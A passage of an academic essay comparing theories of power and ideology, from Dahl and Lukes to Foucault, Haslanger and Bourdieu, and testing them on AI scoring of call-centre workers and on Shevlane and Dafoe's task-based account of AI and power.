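A separate argument about power began in the United States in the 1950s. The sociologist C. Wright Mills claimed that a small elite ran the country, and Floyd Hunter made a similar claim about a city of half a million people. Dahl complained that neither had examined a series of actual decisions. He studied decisions in New Haven about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He recorded whose proposals succeeded, whose failed and who vetoed what, then counted each participant's successes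 and defeats. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl and his colleagues concluded that no single elite ruled.

Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view. On this view, power consists in winning open conflicts, so an observer can identify it by watching who wins. It treats people's interests as whatever they say they want. At the call centre, a researcher following Dahl would count the disputes about scores and find almost none.

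The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that this method misses the issues that never come up for decision. They drew on E. E. Schattschneider's remark that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". They argued that a group has power to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of conflicts, and that it may do so without realising. The barriers include rules of procedure, rituals and widely held values. They often benefit a minority, but Bachrach and Baratz thought they could also favour a majority.

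They used the term "nondecision" for a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Suppose the call centre holds a monthly staff meeting where workers can always discuss how many points politeness should be worth, but whether software should score a call from someone whose husband has just died is never on the agenda. An observer could find this power by reading the agendas and asking workers what they had given up trying to raise.

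Dahl's supporters asked how anyone could verify something that had not happened. Bachrach and Baratz then conceded that there must be some observable conflict, even if it is hidden. If nobody has a grievance, the researcher has to assume that people really agree.

Lukes rejects that assumption, because power may be why nobody has a grievance. His third dimension is the power to prevent grievances by shaping people's "perceptions, cognitions and preferences" so that they accept their place. He cites John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian women came to accept their subjection, and Bourdieu's work on habitus, the dispositions people acquire from their upbringing and surroundings. In both, people see their condition as natural, and may even value it, without recognising where their desires came from.

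In the 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes adds that the three dimensions affect one another. Censorship can lead people to censor themselves, and they may end up believing in limits they first accepted out of fear. A worker who keeps quiet about her scores to avoid a warning could come to think there was never much to complain about. Lukes also says that this power can exist without anyone deliberately exercising it, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate effects.

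### The problem of real interests

Contented workers pose a problem for Lukes. They may not complain because they know the scoring is good for them, or because their employer has shaped what they want. In 1974, Lukes distinguished these cases by whether the workers are worse off. A's influence over B counted as power only if it went against B's interests. If B has no complaint, these must be B's real interests rather than the ones B expresses. Real interests are what would be good for B or what B would want if not misled. Without some claim about real interests, a teacher who gave a pupil a love of music would be dominating the pupil.

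The political scientist Nelson Polsby had already objected to this kind of claim in 1963. If an analyst can assign real interests to a class, he can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him, and nothing they do could prove him wrong. He could take a protest by the call-centre workers as evidence that the scoring is against their interests, and the absence of protest as evidence that their employer has deceived them.

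One reply to the objection is to let the workers decide under better conditions. Lukes suggested in 1974 that real interests are what B would choose when relatively free of A's power. This makes the claim partly testable, because a researcher could ask workers who have left, or see what happens when a new manager makes the score optional. But nobody chooses free of all influence, so the researcher has to decide which influences invalidate a choice.

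Another approach holds that some things are part of a good life whether or not a person wants them. Lukes considers this in the second edition, according to melonsea's student review, *A Critical Review on Power*. The reviewer accuses him of inconsistency because he treats interests as objective but tries to identify them in a way that doesn't fit that view. But the two approaches can be combined. For example, whether a diet suits someone is an objective matter, and what she says after trying it is still good evidence of whether it does.

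Lukes conceded in 2005 that he had been wrong to define power by its exercise, since power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use. He had also been wrong to tie power to harm, because people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. He had described domination, which is only one kind of power. He had also written as if A and B each had a single set of interests, when everyone's interests are multiple and conflicting.

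With these concessions, Lukes can say that the call centre has power over its workers without deciding whether the scoring harms them. But he still faces the problem of real interests when he says that the call centre dominates them by misleading them, because that requires a claim about what is good for them. He admits that "false consciousness" brings back bad historical memories and can sound patronising, but he keeps the idea and denies that it is inherently paternalist. In the preface in Circus Bazaar, he also warns that looking for hidden power can lead to unsupported accusations and, at the extreme, to conspiracy theories.

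### Ideology without false beliefs

In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, the American philosopher Sally Haslanger (2021) starts from the shared meanings that let people coordinate, and she thinks it is a mistake to look for ideology mainly in people's heads. In a classroom, for example, a blackboard and a desk mark the front, and everyone knows what to do there. She calls a network of such meanings, including symbols, stories and default assumptions, a cultural technē, and nobody could do without one. For Haslanger, an ideology is a cultural technē that has "gone wrong", either because it stops people from recognising what is valuable or because it organises them in unjust ways.

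Ideology in this sense may produce beliefs, but it doesn't consist of them, and the beliefs needn't be false. A call-centre worker may correctly believe that a sharp tone loses points, that managers treat the score as a measure of quality, and that low scorers earn less. If there is an injustice, it lies in the practice of treating the score as a measure of quality and basing pay on it.

Haslanger calls her view Althusserian, and she finds a similar idea in Foucault, who rejected the concept of ideology. On her view, people learn a role when others treat them as if they already occupied it, as when a child becomes a student by going to school and responding to the teacher. People can become fluent in a practice they despise, and they may comply with it because resistance brings punishment, or because they depend on coordinating with others and have no better way to do it.

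This makes real interests harder to identify, because the practice being criticized has helped shape the person whose interests are in question. Haslanger, using herself as an example, says she has an interest in fluently occupying the position of a white woman, because failing to do so would harm her, and also in overturning the unjust system that makes the position matter. Likewise, a worker who scores 84 may have an interest both in keeping her bonus and in ending the scoring.

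Haslanger uses an idea from the political theorist Danielle Allen to identify who gains. Some people lose out in any democracy, but in an unjust society the same group repeatedly makes the sacrifices while another group benefits. An observer can look for that pattern without knowing what anyone thinks.

Critics of ideology also have to justify their own position, and Haslanger takes three challenges from the philosopher Robin Celikates. The normative challenge is to explain what makes an ideology bad and whether the critic needs objective moral truths to say so. Haslanger replies that people know some moral truths, such as that the Atlantic slave trade was wrong, without having a theory of justice. The critic only has to recognise injustice, as a person can tell that a meal has made her ill without knowing the ideal diet. In less obvious cases, she thinks a new description can reveal what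 the usual one hides. Someone who comes to see wage labour as exploitation will no longer think capitalism is harmless, though whether the comparison holds is an open question.

The epistemological challenge is to explain from what standpoint a critic can judge ideology, since it may have shaped her too, and which members of an oppressed group she should listen to. Haslanger proposes consciousness raising, in which people in the same position compare experiences. It often begins with a "gut refusal" to go along with something. That could be mere displeasure, so they ask one another whether they are at fault, whether one person is behaving badly, or whether the same thing keeps happening to people like them. They may need new words for what they find. They then propose a cause, test it against social science, and make a moral claim on others.

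In one of her examples, girls at a high school in Maryland learned in 2019 that male students had rated their looks from 5.5 to 9.4, to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. Forty girls protested at the main office, and the school then held a two-and-a-half-hour discussion in which several of them described harassment and abuse. The boy responsible later said that where such talk is normal, making a list doesn't seem so terrible. The case shows how a group can turn a complaint about one boy into a criticism of a practice. We learn less from it about people who are content, since these girls were already upset and had the #MeToo movement to draw on.

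Neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccines also think they have seen through the official story. Haslanger would exclude their claims because they fail the empirical test. But she admits that evidence can't refute some misguided claims, and that her argument is seriously incomplete without criteria for objectivity. She doesn't expect everyone in an oppressed group to agree with the critic. A warranted complaint gives members who disagree a reason to reconsider the practice, but they may still have stronger reasons to keep it.

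The explanatory challenge is to say what holds so many different mechanisms together as one ideology, and how criticism could disrupt them. Haslanger denies that there has to be one ideology. Various social meanings may combine by accident to produce an unjust result, and because they don't fit together perfectly, critics can find gaps to exploit. She says a theory of critique needn't explain how the mechanisms work together, though anyone who wants to change the system will need to know. This reply means she doesn't have to find a hidden unity, but it weakens the case that ideology explains AI's effects. Someone who wants to predict how workers will respond to scoring software needs to know which meanings matter and how they interact.

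### Where the theories disagree about the call centre

A worker may think the scoring is a swindle and say so to her friends, but still check her number every morning and soften her voice on the phone. Lukes would find little of his third dimension of power here, because she has a grievance. She complies because of the bonus and the warnings, and perhaps because the scheme never comes up at the staff meeting. Przeworski would say she consents, since she acts as if she could do better within the scheme. For Althusser, her routine matters more than her private opinion. Haslanger could call the practice ideological even with the worker's beliefs as they are, provided the practice is unjust or hides something of value.

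Now suppose the bonus is generous and the software has stopped supervisors from favouring their friends. The workers like the software and understand how it works. Przeworski would say they had struck a bargain and were not deluded. Lukes would have trouble showing that anyone had misled them about their interests. Marx and Engels would accept that the employer's and the workers' interests overlap for now, but would still ask who owns the system. Haslanger might object that a checklist leaves no room for the value of a long, kind conversation with a grieving customer, even if every worker is happy with the result.

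These theories also disagree about whether a particular person or group holds the power. Lukes has to name an agent, such as the employer, even if that agent never intended the effect. Marx and Engels would name a class. Althusser and Haslanger don't need to name either, so they can more easily describe a case where the workers' outlook comes from default settings that neither the employer nor the software company thought much about.

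These differences affect what counts as evidence. Recent reports from real call centres mostly describe distrust of AI scoring. This is evidence against the claim that employers there have shaped workers' wants so thoroughly that no grievance arises. It is much weaker evidence against Althusser or Haslanger, who would ask whether workers who distrust the scoring still work as it requires.

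## Theories of how systems of thought form the people who are governed

A call-centre worker who thinks the scoring is a swindle may still think of herself as "a 70". Foucault asked how it became possible to describe people this way, and what kind of control the descriptions allowed. He argued that power and knowledge produce each other, and his clearest example is the examination.

### How an examination produces a case

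*The means of correct training*, a chapter of Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1977), describes techniques that spread through European armies, schools, hospitals and workshops, mostly in the eighteenth century. The first is observation. At the École Militaire in Paris, pupils slept in single rooms along a corridor, with an officer on either side of each group of ten. The latrines had half-doors so the supervisor could see the pupils' heads and legs. Large factories employed clerks and foremen to watch how promptly and keenly people worked, as well as what they produced.

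The staff then compared what they saw with a norm. A law divides acts into the permitted and the forbidden, but a norm places everyone on a scale, so a pupil can offend by being slow. The Christian Schools, a French Catholic teaching order, used points. A boy who had to copy out catechism questions might be excused in exchange for six points, and if he held a privilege worth ten, the teacher gave him back the other four. The École Militaire sorted its pupils by conduct. The "very good" wore silver epaulettes, the "bad" wore brown wool, and for a time a "shameful" class wore sackcloth. Pupils could move between classes, so the ranks were themselves rewards and punishments.

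An examination combines observing people with comparing them, and records the results in writing. In 1661 the Hôtel-Dieu hospital in Paris asked its physician to visit daily, and by 1771 it had one living on the premises. Hospital registers let doctors compare patients, follow epidemics and calculate averages. Each patient became what Foucault calls a "case", both something to be known and someone to be treated, trained or corrected.

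Doctors could gather this knowledge only because the hospital kept many patients in one place under regular inspection. Staff then used it to decide what to do with the next patient, and it helped doctors gain authority over the religious staff. In this sense, power and knowledge produce each other. Foucault concludes that power "produces reality; it produces domains of objects and rituals of truth". It also produces the individual as someone who has a file, is assigned a level and is measured against the average. Detailed written accounts of a person's life had once been a privilege of kings and heroes, but the most extensive files were now kept on children, patients and prisoners.

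AI scoring in a call centre follows the same steps. The software records the worker, compares her with a standard, and stores an average and a list of weaknesses, which a manager uses to coach her. The score is a norm because it rates every worker against the standard every day, whereas a speed camera is closer to a law because it records only drivers who exceed the limit.

Foucault's evidence consists largely of regulations, building plans and teaching manuals. These are good evidence of what officials wanted and of how similar their methods were in very different institutions, but not of whether pupils came to see themselves as the school ranked them. One of his own sources, an article in the eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie*, reports that factory workers under harsh supervision either cost more or left soon after they arrived. Winiecki and Wigman's ethnography of a call centre is better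 evidence of how people come to see themselves, because they studied the employees directly.

### Why Foucault distrusted the word "ideology"

In *Truth and Power*, an interview with Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino, Foucault says he finds the notion of ideology hard to use because people always contrast it with something that is supposed to be the truth. He would rather study how statements come to count as true. He says medicine changed within 25 or 30 years around the end of the eighteenth century. Doctors made new discoveries, but they also changed how they spoke and what they looked at, and therefore which statements they considered worth checking.

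Foucault would ask how an employer's checklist came to be accepted as the authority on what happened in a conversation, even if a score of 62 is accurate by that checklist.

Foucault's next objection is that ideology presupposes a subject. Ideology can only mislead people who already have minds and wants of their own, whereas Foucault wants to explain how people became subjects of a certain kind. He also objects that ideology is always secondary to something else, usually the economy. Prisons and asylums have little economic importance, so Marxists in France had paid them little attention. He concludes that the notion needs "circumspection", but he doesn't rule out using it.

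The complaints don't apply equally to everyone who uses the word "ideology". Lukes does describe people whose wants someone has shaped against their interests, but Althusser already held that institutions make subjects, and Haslanger doesn't require ideology to be false. Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, calls Foucault's understanding of ideology critique "somewhat crude" and doubts that anyone really believes distorted ideas are the only thing preventing social change. She still credits him with showing that modern power affects people more through their practices than through their beliefs. If so, a leaflet that convinced every worker the scoring was unfair would achieve little as long as they still logged in each morning and worked to raise their scores.

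When Shevlane and Dafoe concede that they neglect "systems of thought", they mention Foucault's earlier works, which he himself criticises in *Truth and Power*. *The Order of Things* (1966) described the rules that determine which statements a science will accept, but he says it lacked an account of the effects of power. *Discipline and Punish* supplies one, describing many techniques such as timetables, registers and marks. Somebody has to perform nearly all of these techniques, so Foucault's later work is hard to use in support of an argument that sets systems of thought against tasks.

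### Capacities, communication and power

Foucault (1982), in *The Subject and Power*, defines the exercise of power as action upon other people's actions, including actions they have not yet taken. To govern people is to "structure the possible field of action of others". In *Foucault Interview*, he says that he exercises power if he uses his age, social position or knowledge to get you to behave in a certain way while leaving you free. Taking you by the hand and forcing you to go somewhere is mere physical force.

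Foucault holds that power requires the person subject to it to have some freedom. He says that slavery "is not a power relationship when man is in chains", because a chained man has no range of responses. Dahl also defines power by A's effect on what B does, but his definition doesn't exclude force. Shevlane and Dafoe count a physical barrier as a restriction, and therefore as power over whoever it stops. For Foucault, a wall that closes off every option would be a physical constraint, and it could involve power only if it left people a choice, such as whether to go round by a gate.

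He distinguishes power from capacity and communication, which usually accompany it. Capacity is the ability to "modify, use, consume, or destroy" things, whether it comes from people's bodies or their tools. Communication passes on information through language or other signs. It can have effects of power, but those effects are not simply an aspect of the communication. In practice the three overlap. A school teaches skills, communicates through lessons and questions, and keeps order through surveillance, rewards and a hierarchy.

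This distinction matters for accounts of AI that start from capabilities. Most of what Carlsmith calls power, such as money and computing capacity, is closer to capacity in Foucault's sense. A test of whether a chatbot's messages change people's minds measures an effect of communication. It shows that the chatbot can influence behaviour under test conditions, but not who will be in a position to use that influence, or whether people will treat the chatbot as an authority when no researcher has asked them to read its messages.

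Foucault says that an analysis of power relations has to establish five things, which can be put as questions about the call centre:

- What differences let some people act on others? The employer owns the business and can dismiss the workers, who need wages.
- What do those who act on others want? Here it is probably profit, and perhaps a quiet life for the managers.
- What means do they use? They use recording, scoring, bonuses and warnings.
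- What institutions are involved? There are employment contracts, a chain of command and a habit of monthly reviews.
- How refined are the methods, and what do they cost? The software is cheap for each call, but workers may resist it or resign.

A list of tasks answers the question about means in detail and much of the one about cost. Shevlane and Dafoe's background power resources cover some of the differences and institutions. Foucault adds that the differences both result from power relations and make them possible. For example, a year of scores creates a difference between high and low scorers, which managers can then use to decide who gets the better shifts.

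Lukes criticises Foucault for attributing power to impersonal forces. The first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976) partly supports this criticism. In it, Foucault calls power "both intentional and nonsubjective" (quoted in *Could you define the sense you give the word 'political'?*), which means roughly that the people involved have aims, but nobody chose the overall pattern. In the 1982 essay, however, Foucault writes that talk of mechanisms of power makes sense only if "certain persons exercise power over others", a position closer to Dahl's than Foucault's reputation suggests.

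An article about generative AI, *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, rejects the distinction between capacity and power. It argues that Foucault was wrong to exclude everything non-human from power relations, and that the exclusion is itself an exercise of power. This argument resembles the objection to speciesism that people use the difference between humans and animals to justify mistreating animals. The article draws on Martin Heidegger's account of tools that break or go missing, and claims that generative AI resists its users by producing outputs that go beyond what they asked for. It proposes the word "datapolitics" for a form of power that treats both humans and AI as programmable information to predict what they might do.

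This is a reinterpretation and offers no data about how people and AI systems affect one another. It also makes resistance very easy to find. Foucault had in mind someone who could act differently, but an AI system can surprise its user without having that ability. A stronger case might start from AI agents that choose their own steps towards a goal, since directing one is closer to acting on another's actions than using a hammer is.

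### Why resist domination?

Fraser thinks Foucault describes modern power well but cannot explain what is wrong with it. Foucault says he sets aside the question of which power is legitimate, yet he writes about "domination" and "subjugation" and calls for resistance. Fraser asks why struggle is preferable to submission. A reader of *Discipline and Punish* might answer that the disciplines treat people as things to be manipulated and violate their autonomy, but that answer relies on the kind of liberal principle that Foucault claims to do without and tends to treat as an instrument of domination.

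According to Freyenhagen's *A minimum of domination* (2026), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly charged that Foucault's criticism amounts to "arbitrary partisanship". On this view, Foucault can describe in detail how the call centre's scoring forms the workers but has no basis for siding with them.

Freyenhagen replies that Foucault stated his position openly. In a January 1984 interview, Foucault said there can be no society without power relations and that the problem is to let people play these games of power "with a minimum of domination". Freyenhagen reconstructs this as a continuum that depends on how far people can resist and how far they can reverse their positions. Open games, in which anyone may come out on top, are at one end. A professor has power over a student, but the student can contest a mark or make a formal complaint. Domination is at the other end. Foucault's example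 is the wife in an eighteenth- or nineteenth-century marriage, who could be unfaithful to her husband, take his money or refuse him sex, but could never reverse the situation.

An observer can therefore check whether workers can see the criteria, whether they can challenge a score and win, and whether they ever get to score the managers. Social Europe reported milder feelings where workers could challenge a score, which fits Freyenhagen's reading but would fit most other theories too.

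The reply shows what Foucault opposed but does less to explain why anyone else should oppose it. Freyenhagen argues that critics who demand a philosophical foundation assume a narrow view of criticism, and that someone can treat domination as an evil without first proving a principle. That seems reasonable, since Haslanger makes much the same point about slavery. The argument helps less when people disagree about a particular case, such as when an employer says the scoring is fair because it applies equally to everyone. In *The Politics of Our Selves*, Allen concedes more to the critics. She thinks Foucault's work can be used to answer the charge that it leaves no room for agency and autonomy, but she turns to Habermas for help with the problems that remain.

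Freyenhagen's reading also reintroduces something that looks like ideology. He distinguishes states of domination from "effects of domination", which arise when people accept a power relation as more fixed than it would otherwise be, and so help to fix it. Workers who assume that every call centre must score its staff would be an example. But if they could get rid of the scoring, their assumption is partly mistaken, and Foucault wanted to avoid criticism that depends on separating truth from error.

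### Can something found everywhere explain anything?

Suppose a Foucauldian visits the contented call centre and a discontented one with the same software, and reports that power is at work in both. This doesn't help explain why one issues five warnings a month and the other fifty. Fraser makes the related complaint that Foucault "calls too many different sorts of things power". He includes both the rules for what counts as a scientific claim, which every science needs, and the coercion of people into giving information about themselves, which people might be able to do without.

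Foucault's defenders can point out that he denied there was any single thing called Power. He studied particular relations, and the five questions above are meant to show how one relation differs from another. An observer who asked them might learn that workers at the second call centre had a union, or that managers there kept changing the criteria. Finding power relations in both places is then only the start of an explanation.

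Freyenhagen adds that power relations can exist everywhere without domination being everywhere. This answers critics who read Foucault as saying that nobody can escape. Schubert, in *Freedom as Critique*, counts Habermas and Fraser among those who thought Foucault had left no room for freedom or resistance. The complaint about explanation still partly stands, because the five questions only help if somebody asks them about specific places and compares the answers. Writers who simply announce that a new technology is an apparatus of power haven't done this.

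### Bourdieu on domination that goes unrecognised

Pierre Bourdieu kept more of the older theory. He used the term "symbolic power" for domination that works because the people involved don't recognise it as domination. *Language and Symbolic Power* discusses a ceremony for a poet who wrote in Béarnais, a local language of south-west France. The mayor of Pau gave a speech in Béarnais, and a newspaper reported that this greatly moved the audience. Béarnais was the audience's own language, so they could take the speech as a generous gesture only because they accepted French as the proper language for official occasions. By accepting this, they had helped to maintain the higher status of French, which allowed the mayor to gain credit for speaking Béarnais.

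That audience misrecognised an unequal relation between two languages as a fact about which one was more dignified, and they could do so without holding a false belief about politics. Unlike Foucault, Bourdieu thinks people fail to see something, so he has to explain how a sociologist can see it.

One way is to look for people who exclude themselves. In *Distinction* (1979), Bourdieu examined French opinion surveys and found that people with less schooling more often gave no answer to political questions. He argued that many of them felt they weren't entitled to an opinion. The pattern supports this, though lack of interest or information could also produce it. A researcher could try to separate these explanations by checking whether the same people express political opinions freely among friends.

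AI could exercise symbolic power in everyday tasks. Suppose a worker asks a chatbot to make an email to her manager sound professional, and it removes every trace of how people talk where she grew up. If she thinks her own English is simply worse, she and the chatbot have both helped to keep one way of speaking ranked above another, even though she asked for the change and may well benefit from it.

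### Hacking on people who change to fit their labels

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking studied what happens after experts classify people. Unlike the quarks that physicists classify, people may learn how they have been classified and change as a result, and then the experts have to revise what they thought they knew. Hacking called this the looping effect.

His best-known case is multiple personality, an extremely rare diagnosis until psychiatrists in North America began to make it more often around 1970. The early patients typically had two or three personalities. As books, television programmes and specialist clinics spread the idea, far more people showed the symptoms, and within about a decade the average patient had 17 personalities. Doctors then added the new symptoms to their description of the disorder.

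Hacking thought the diagnosis gave unhappy people a way to be unhappy that had hardly been available before, and he didn't think the patients were faking. But we can't tell from the figures alone how much patients changed and how much doctors became readier to see extra personalities. To separate the two, we would need records of behaviour made by people who didn't know the diagnosis.

The looping effect is easier to test than most of the ideas in this section because it predicts a sequence. In a call centre, workers would learn that the software gives higher scores for a warm tone and begin to sound warm all the time. The employer would then find that warmth no longer distinguished good calls from bad ones and change the criteria. Workers who never saw their scores should change less, though they might still change somewhat, since Hacking allowed that a label can affect people through the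 way others treat them.

### Algorithmic governmentality and generative AI

Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher, argues that data-driven government can work without this loop. She and Thomas Berns set out the idea of algorithmic governmentality in 2013. It begins with the automatic collection of huge amounts of data, often traces that people leave without noticing. Software then searches the data for correlations, with little need for a prior theory about what causes what. Finally, organisations use the resulting profiles to anticipate what people will do and to change their surroundings before they do it.

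In the examination as Foucault describes it, a teacher or doctor has to deal with an individual, who learns her rank and may try to improve it. Rouvroy and Berns claim that algorithmic government mostly bypasses the individual. It uses fragments of data about each person and profiles that cover many people, and nobody asks her to explain herself. The norm seems to come from the data, so she has no rule to dispute. They think this makes it harder for people to become subjects who can give reasons and object.

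Rouvroy and Berns's argument is philosophical and does not rest on a study of people under such a system. Call centres give it mixed support. Where an employer shows workers their scores, the software resembles an examination, and Foucault and Hacking describe it better. Rouvroy and Berns's argument would better fit software that sends difficult customers to whichever worker is least likely to resign, without telling her. That worker has harder days than her colleagues, but she has no score to describe herself by and may never find out why her days are harder.

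More recently, Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, apply Foucault to language models, which they describe as a new apparatus of power-knowledge. They argue that when a model answers a medical or historical question, it retrieves information and also gives an account of what can be known and how. That account reflects the texts that dominate the training data, such as those from formal publishers and from English-speaking and Western countries. They don't treat this as ordinary bias, since every system of knowledge selects what it includes. They worry that users will take the answers as plain reports on the world, and they want people to learn to question AI systems and take part in governing them.

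Most of this is reinterpretation that Lund and Teel support with other people's research. Their own evidence is a short reading of four guides to AI literacy, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They find that all four teach people to operate AI, check its output and use it responsibly, but none deals substantively with the politics of training data or with taking part in governance. They conclude that the guides treat the learner as a consumer.

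The reading shows what these guides emphasise, although Lund and Teel acknowledge that UNESCO calls students "co-creators" and that Penn State pays attention to equity, labour and democracy. It can't show that following the guides makes anyone more passive, because Lund and Teel didn't study learners. They also say that the institutions that write such material are typically the ones that build AI systems, and that the omission reflects those institutions' interests. Their sample is weak support for that explanation, because none of the four guides comes from an AI company.

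## Whether a list of tasks can hold ideology

Shevlane and Dafoe admit in a few sentences that they neglect ideology and structural power. How much this neglect matters depends on what they go on to claim, and on whether they could treat ideology as another kind of work that machines can do.

### A theory may choose its subject

Critics can complain that Shevlane and Dafoe rule out structural power from the start. Shevlane and Dafoe say that the power they do describe is widespread and important, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint. A better reply is that a theory can choose its subject. They don't make this argument, but Lazar comes close when he limits his account to agents, even though he thinks "power" is arguably a proper word for what structures do to people.

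This reply works only if the conclusions stay within the chosen subject, as most of Shevlane and Dafoe's do. For example, AI could judge behaviour by more concepts than older software even in a society with no ideology.

Shevlane and Dafoe's claims about society as a whole are less secure. They write that technologies like AI have a deep impact because "power relations are key building blocks of social order", and they end by saying that AI will alter those building blocks. How much this changes society depends on how much of the social order rests on people watching, paying, ordering or persuading each other, and how much rests on habits and beliefs that nobody enforces. If people pay their fares mostly because it is the normal thing to do, cheaper enforcement changes less than if they pay only under threat. Shevlane and Dafoe cannot estimate that proportion because they leave out those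 habits and beliefs.

Structure also comes back in their discussion of Uber. Where software lets a firm direct people cheaply, they write, the firm might face "structural pressures" to become their employer, or something like it. This is consistent with their account, which excludes structural power but not structural causes. But the tasks explain only how Uber directs a very large fleet of drivers. To explain why so many people were willing to drive for it, we have to look at things like the local job market.

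The right to choose a subject is a defense of the definition and most of the detail about AI, but not of the claims about social order.

### Ideology as somebody's job

A bolder defence of Shevlane and Dafoe would be that they left nothing out. Spreading ideas takes work. Priests preach them, teachers set essays on them, and editors decide which letters to print. AI can do a good deal of this work.

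Shevlane and Dafoe never make this argument, but their examples could support it. They include recommender systems among their interventions, and they mention a popular program that teachers use to give children points and rate them on qualities such as "displaying grit". A child who spends years under such a program may come to believe that success depends on grit, and an observer could list the steps that taught her this. Lazar gives the example of online platforms during the COVID-19 pandemic, which mostly seemed to want to lead people to reliable health information but still had to choose what to show, exclude and put first. He thinks no neutral choice was available.

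Critics can answer that some ideology has no author and that nobody intended its effect. Lukes and the political scientist Clarissa Hayward disagree about whether such cases involve power. *Nobody to shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2008), their published dialogue, is about cases where society clearly limits some people's freedom but no powerful actor seems responsible.

Hayward and Lukes both reject the views that structures settle everything people do and that power consists only of conscious, intended acts. Their main example is housing in older American cities, where poor people and members of racially oppressed groups struggle to find decent homes they can afford. Some landlords discriminate. Some officials bend or break the law, and others are honest but could help by making a routine decision differently. According to Hayward and Lukes, Lukes would say that all of these people have power,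 including officials who don't see a problem, because each could have made a difference.

But part of the pattern may be just the sum of what renters, buyers, lenders and planners do for their own reasons. None of them could have controlled the result, even by acting together. Lukes calls this structure, and reserves "power" for actors we can reasonably hold responsible. Hayward disagrees. She argues that structural constraints also come from society, fall unequally and can often be changed, so anyone who studies power in order to criticise it should study them too.

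Several things could make the scoring at the call centre seem fair. Managers might campaign for it with posters and team talks. The software might arrive with a league table switched on, and nobody thinks about it, though a product manager could have switched it off. Or the workers might be so used to scores, after years of school marks, credit scores and star ratings, that a number for each phone call seems normal.

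Shevlane and Dafoe's theory covers the campaign, since someone is deliberately trying to change what the workers do. Lukes would add the league table, because he counts unintended effects and failures to act. Hayward would also include the years of marks and ratings, if the result is unequal and people could change it.

To cover the league table, a defender of the task-based view would have to stop requiring that the effect be deliberate. That is a smaller change than it seems, because tasks have side effects. Ranking news stories, for example, can make readers more suspicious of their neighbours even if nobody intends it. But if every side effect of every task counted as power, the term would be far too broad. Lukes avoids this by counting only effects for which somebody is responsible. Judging whether somebody is responsible requires more than a list of capabilities.

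The marks and ratings are even harder for a defender of the list to explain. Each of them took work, since a teacher had to read each essay, but nobody had the job of making numbers seem natural.

A critic of ideology has reason to care about such cases, because people may not know whom to argue with when a belief has no known author. In *A Conversation on Power and Republicanism*, Haugaard and Pettit agree that a significant number of inequalities are structural effects that nobody intended. They add that some structures, including private property, come to look like part of the natural order, which often makes them seem less open to challenge.

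The defender could still say this is a matter for someone else's theory. *Agency and structure* (2008) argues that accounts of structures and accounts of agents can both describe the world without contradicting each other. Which one a writer chooses depends on the question and on where they want to assign responsibility. Lukes makes a related point using the philosopher Peter Morriss's question of why anyone needs a concept of power. People may want to know who can do what (the CIA needs to know whom to bribe), whom to blame, or how free a society leaves its citizens. A list of tasks is a good guide to who can do what. It helps less with assigning blame or judging a society, neither of which Shevlane and Dafoe attempt.

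Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, thinks the two kinds of account don't fit together so easily. He argues that neither Lukes nor Hayward fully shows how power works through both structure and agency, and that neither framework satisfactorily explains every real case. AI scoring may be a difficult case, since the workers accept the software partly because they are used to marks, and the software then gives them a new mark every morning.

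Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, also proposes a test that doesn't require finding a culprit. The test is how far a power relation lets the people it affects help to shape and reshape it. A labour inspector could ask whether the call-centre workers had any say in the criteria without first finding out who made scoring seem normal. Shevlane and Dafoe could adopt this test without changing their theory, but they could use it only to judge whether a use of power was legitimate, not to explain how it worked.

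### What money and authority depend on

Shevlane and Dafoe say that a power-holder needs background power resources as well as tasks. Critics can point out that most of these resources work only while people accept them. A worker fears a warning letter only if she believes her employer can dismiss her and that her colleagues and the courts will go along with it. Shevlane and Dafoe include shame among the incentives a power-holder can use, and say some authority is useful for damaging a person's reputation. But nobody can use a score of 62 to shame a worker if she and everyone she knows think the score is meaningless. On this argument, the theory already includes shared belief but takes it for granted.

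It is reasonable to take one thing for granted in order to study another, and Shevlane and Dafoe make this reply themselves, at least for instructions. They treat why people comply as "exogenous", meaning that the answer comes from outside the theory. They also say that their view complements the study of power resources and does not compete with it.

The method suits the telegraph example because the telegraph probably did little to change how loyal diplomats were to their governments. A historian can therefore hold loyalty fixed and study what the telegraph changed.

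A list of tasks doesn't suit cases where the technology changes what people accept. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school exams, the British government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades, on which university places depend. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reports that the algorithm relied on schools' past results and systematically marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government abandoned the algorithm and went back to teachers' assessments. The government had much the same legal authority throughout, but people stopped accepting the grades because of how it had performed the task.

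The outcry may not have been about the use of a machine, since a committee that lowered the same grades by the same rule might have caused it too. But the critic only needs the case to show that acceptance can change during the events the theory is supposed to explain.

Acceptance can also grow once AI is in use. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that when people let AI systems make important decisions, they hand over legitimacy along with the work, because the results look objective and efficient. At the call centre, a worker might argue with a supervisor who gave her a score of 62 but accept the same score from software because she thinks it is impartial. The employer would then gain authority from the scoring, whereas the theory treats authority as something the employer must already have.

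A defender could repair the theory by adding time, so that what the software does this month affects how much authority the employer has next month. Shevlane and Dafoe's paper doesn't rule this out. But the defender would then have to explain when scoring builds acceptance and when it destroys it, and the tasks alone don't determine that. Gramsci, Bourdieu and Haslanger all tried to explain how people come to accept such arrangements, so the defender would need either their theories or a better one.

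A defender of the task list might do better to argue that belief will matter less in future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that democratic states depend on widespread voluntary compliance even to keep order and collect taxes, and that autocrats also need some popular support or acquiescence. If machines could watch, judge and punish people at almost no cost, a ruler could stay in power even if widely despised. A complete list of tasks would then be closer to a complete account of power than it is now. It would still not explain why the people who run and guard the machines go along with the ruler, unless machines did those jobs too.

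### Who decides what counts as polite

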